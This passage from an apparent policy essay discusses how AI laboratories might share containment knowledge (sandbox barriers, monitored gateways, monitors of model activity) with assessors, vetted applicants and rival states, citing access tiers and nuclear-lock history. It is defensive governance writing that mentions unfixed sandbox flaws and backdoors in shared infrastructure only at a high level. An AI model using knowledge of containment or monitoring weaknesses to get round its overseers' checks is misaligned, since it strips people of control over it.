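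Under such terms, an assessor could probably tell the public that a barrier had failed, but might have to leave out how the laboratory repaired it. A laboratory could also redact a useful containment method on the grounds that it would help competitors. To prevent this, the agreements could allow redactions about containment only for security reasons and let assessors alert other affected evaluators immediately.

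Before the METR team started work, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not independent enough, had too few staff, and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. This is a serious objection to treating METR as a regulator, but it matters less for sharing lessons about containment, which requires permission to publish but no power over Anthropic. However, an assessor that fears losing its access may not argue hard against redactions.

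### Getting into the restricted tier

Unfixed flaws and unedited incident records should go only to people who can use them safely, so someone has to check the applicants. Hurel and colleagues addressed the similar problem of how much of a closed AI model a developer should show to outside evaluators. They consulted 39 experts, in three workshops and individually, including laboratory staff and Omer Nevo of Irregular. Google supported the project.

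The paper uses three levels of access proposed by Jacob Charnock and colleagues. At the lowest level, AL1, evaluators can question a model and read its answers. At AL2, they get a partial view of its inner workings and can train it further on their own data. At AL3, they can see everything, including the model's weights and training data. The scheme also covers the environment around the model, with running code at AL2 and full access to the infrastructure and its network configurations at AL3. Another organisation's live configuration is therefore in the most restricted class, alongside the weights.

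Hurel and colleagues then rated the security risks of each type of access as low, medium or high, and found some risk at every level of access. Stolen passwords, and access that continues after the work has ended, made the other dangers worse whatever the evaluator was doing. The ratings are expert judgements, which the paper calls indicative. Those for the environment around a model cover only AL1 and AL2, so the ratings give little guidance on the case that matters most for containment.

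The recommended safeguards apply better to containment knowledge. They include vetting the organisation, screening its staff, assessing its security before granting access, limiting access to what the task requires and making credentials expire automatically. A body holding this knowledge could vary the checks according to the request.

| Request | What the body should check | When access ends |
|---|---|---|
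| A warning to stop using a setting | A working contact address | It doesn't need to |
| Details of an unfixed flaw | That the applicant can help to repair it or has to protect an affected system, and can store the details safely | When the fix is public |
| An unedited incident record | The purpose, the named readers and the consent of any victim it identifies | After an agreed period |
| Another organisation's live configuration | That the owner has appointed the applicant to inspect it, on the owner's machines | On the last day of the inspection |

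Suppose the firm of six asks for the details of an unfixed flaw in its sandbox. The body confirms that the firm uses the sandbox and has a contract for a hacking test, but finds that the firm's staff share one password for their files. The body should withhold the details but still send the warning, which tells the firm enough to postpone its test.

The laboratories should not decide alone who receives the restricted methods, because they could shut out competitors or critics in the name of security. Hurel and colleagues want evaluators, developers and policymakers to design the rules together. It would also help to give written reasons for each refusal and allow appeals to someone outside the laboratories. Ability to pay would be a poor test for access, since a criminal group may have more money than a university.

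### Sharing with a rival state

Vetting would normally exclude a rival state's laboratories and agencies. But a containment failure there could harm people anywhere, and if safety depends heavily on the least careful evaluator, excluding rivals is also dangerous.

The United States faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s it began to fit them with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised detonation. A Soviet weapon without such a lock also endangered Americans, and the United States shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied such decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, which cites Ding, both countries saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain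 without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. A Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech in December 1962.

Ding argues that whether rivals can share a technology depends partly on its complexity. One country can describe a simple device and let the other build its own, but a complex device requires engineers from both sides to work together for a long time, and each side may learn how the other's weapons work. In the 1990s the United States turned down a Chinese request for help with locks for its nuclear weapons. After 2001 it spent heavily on helping Pakistan guard its weapons, but *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the help did not include the locks, and that Pakistani officials had worried about hidden switches in American equipment.

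Some containment methods are like the early locks. An American engineer could explain in a few minutes that all of an agent's traffic should pass through a monitored gateway, and a Chinese laboratory could build one without help. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity is more like the later locks, because adapting it to another model might require the two laboratories to show each other how their models work.

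The same 2025 paper on rivals names four dangers in such cooperation: it may advance AI everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information or create an opening for sabotage. The paper finds shared protocols, and methods of verifying claims about AI systems, less risky than shared infrastructure or evaluation methods. Protocols mostly contain what both sides already know, while infrastructure has many uses, some of them harmful, and a partner could hide a backdoor in it. The paper suggests developing the code for jointly built verification tools in the open and paying people to find flaws, which would also address worries like Pakistan's.

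By this reasoning, rivals could safely agree on when to stop a test, what counts as an incident and how to warn each other. General designs would often be safe to share too. The paper says frameworks such as Inspect probably don't expose sensitive information, but that infrastructure built on a country's existing systems might.

Another good argument against sharing is that better containment may speed up a rival's work. A rival that avoided interruptions like those of 2026 could move faster, including on agents built to hack other countries. Suppose a rival runs 100 dangerous tests a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident. If a shared method halves that chance, the expected number of accidents falls as long as the rival runs fewer than 200 tests a year. But a government that fears the rival's deliberate attacks more than its accidents could reasonably refuse to share,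 even if sharing would make accidents rarer.

It is too late to restrict much containment knowledge, because laboratories in any country can already download Inspect, METR's platform and the American agencies' guidance. Governments can still withhold details of unfixed flaws, and they should, because a hostile intelligence service could use them against every laboratory with the same sandbox. The public warning would still let laboratories in that service's own country stop their tests.
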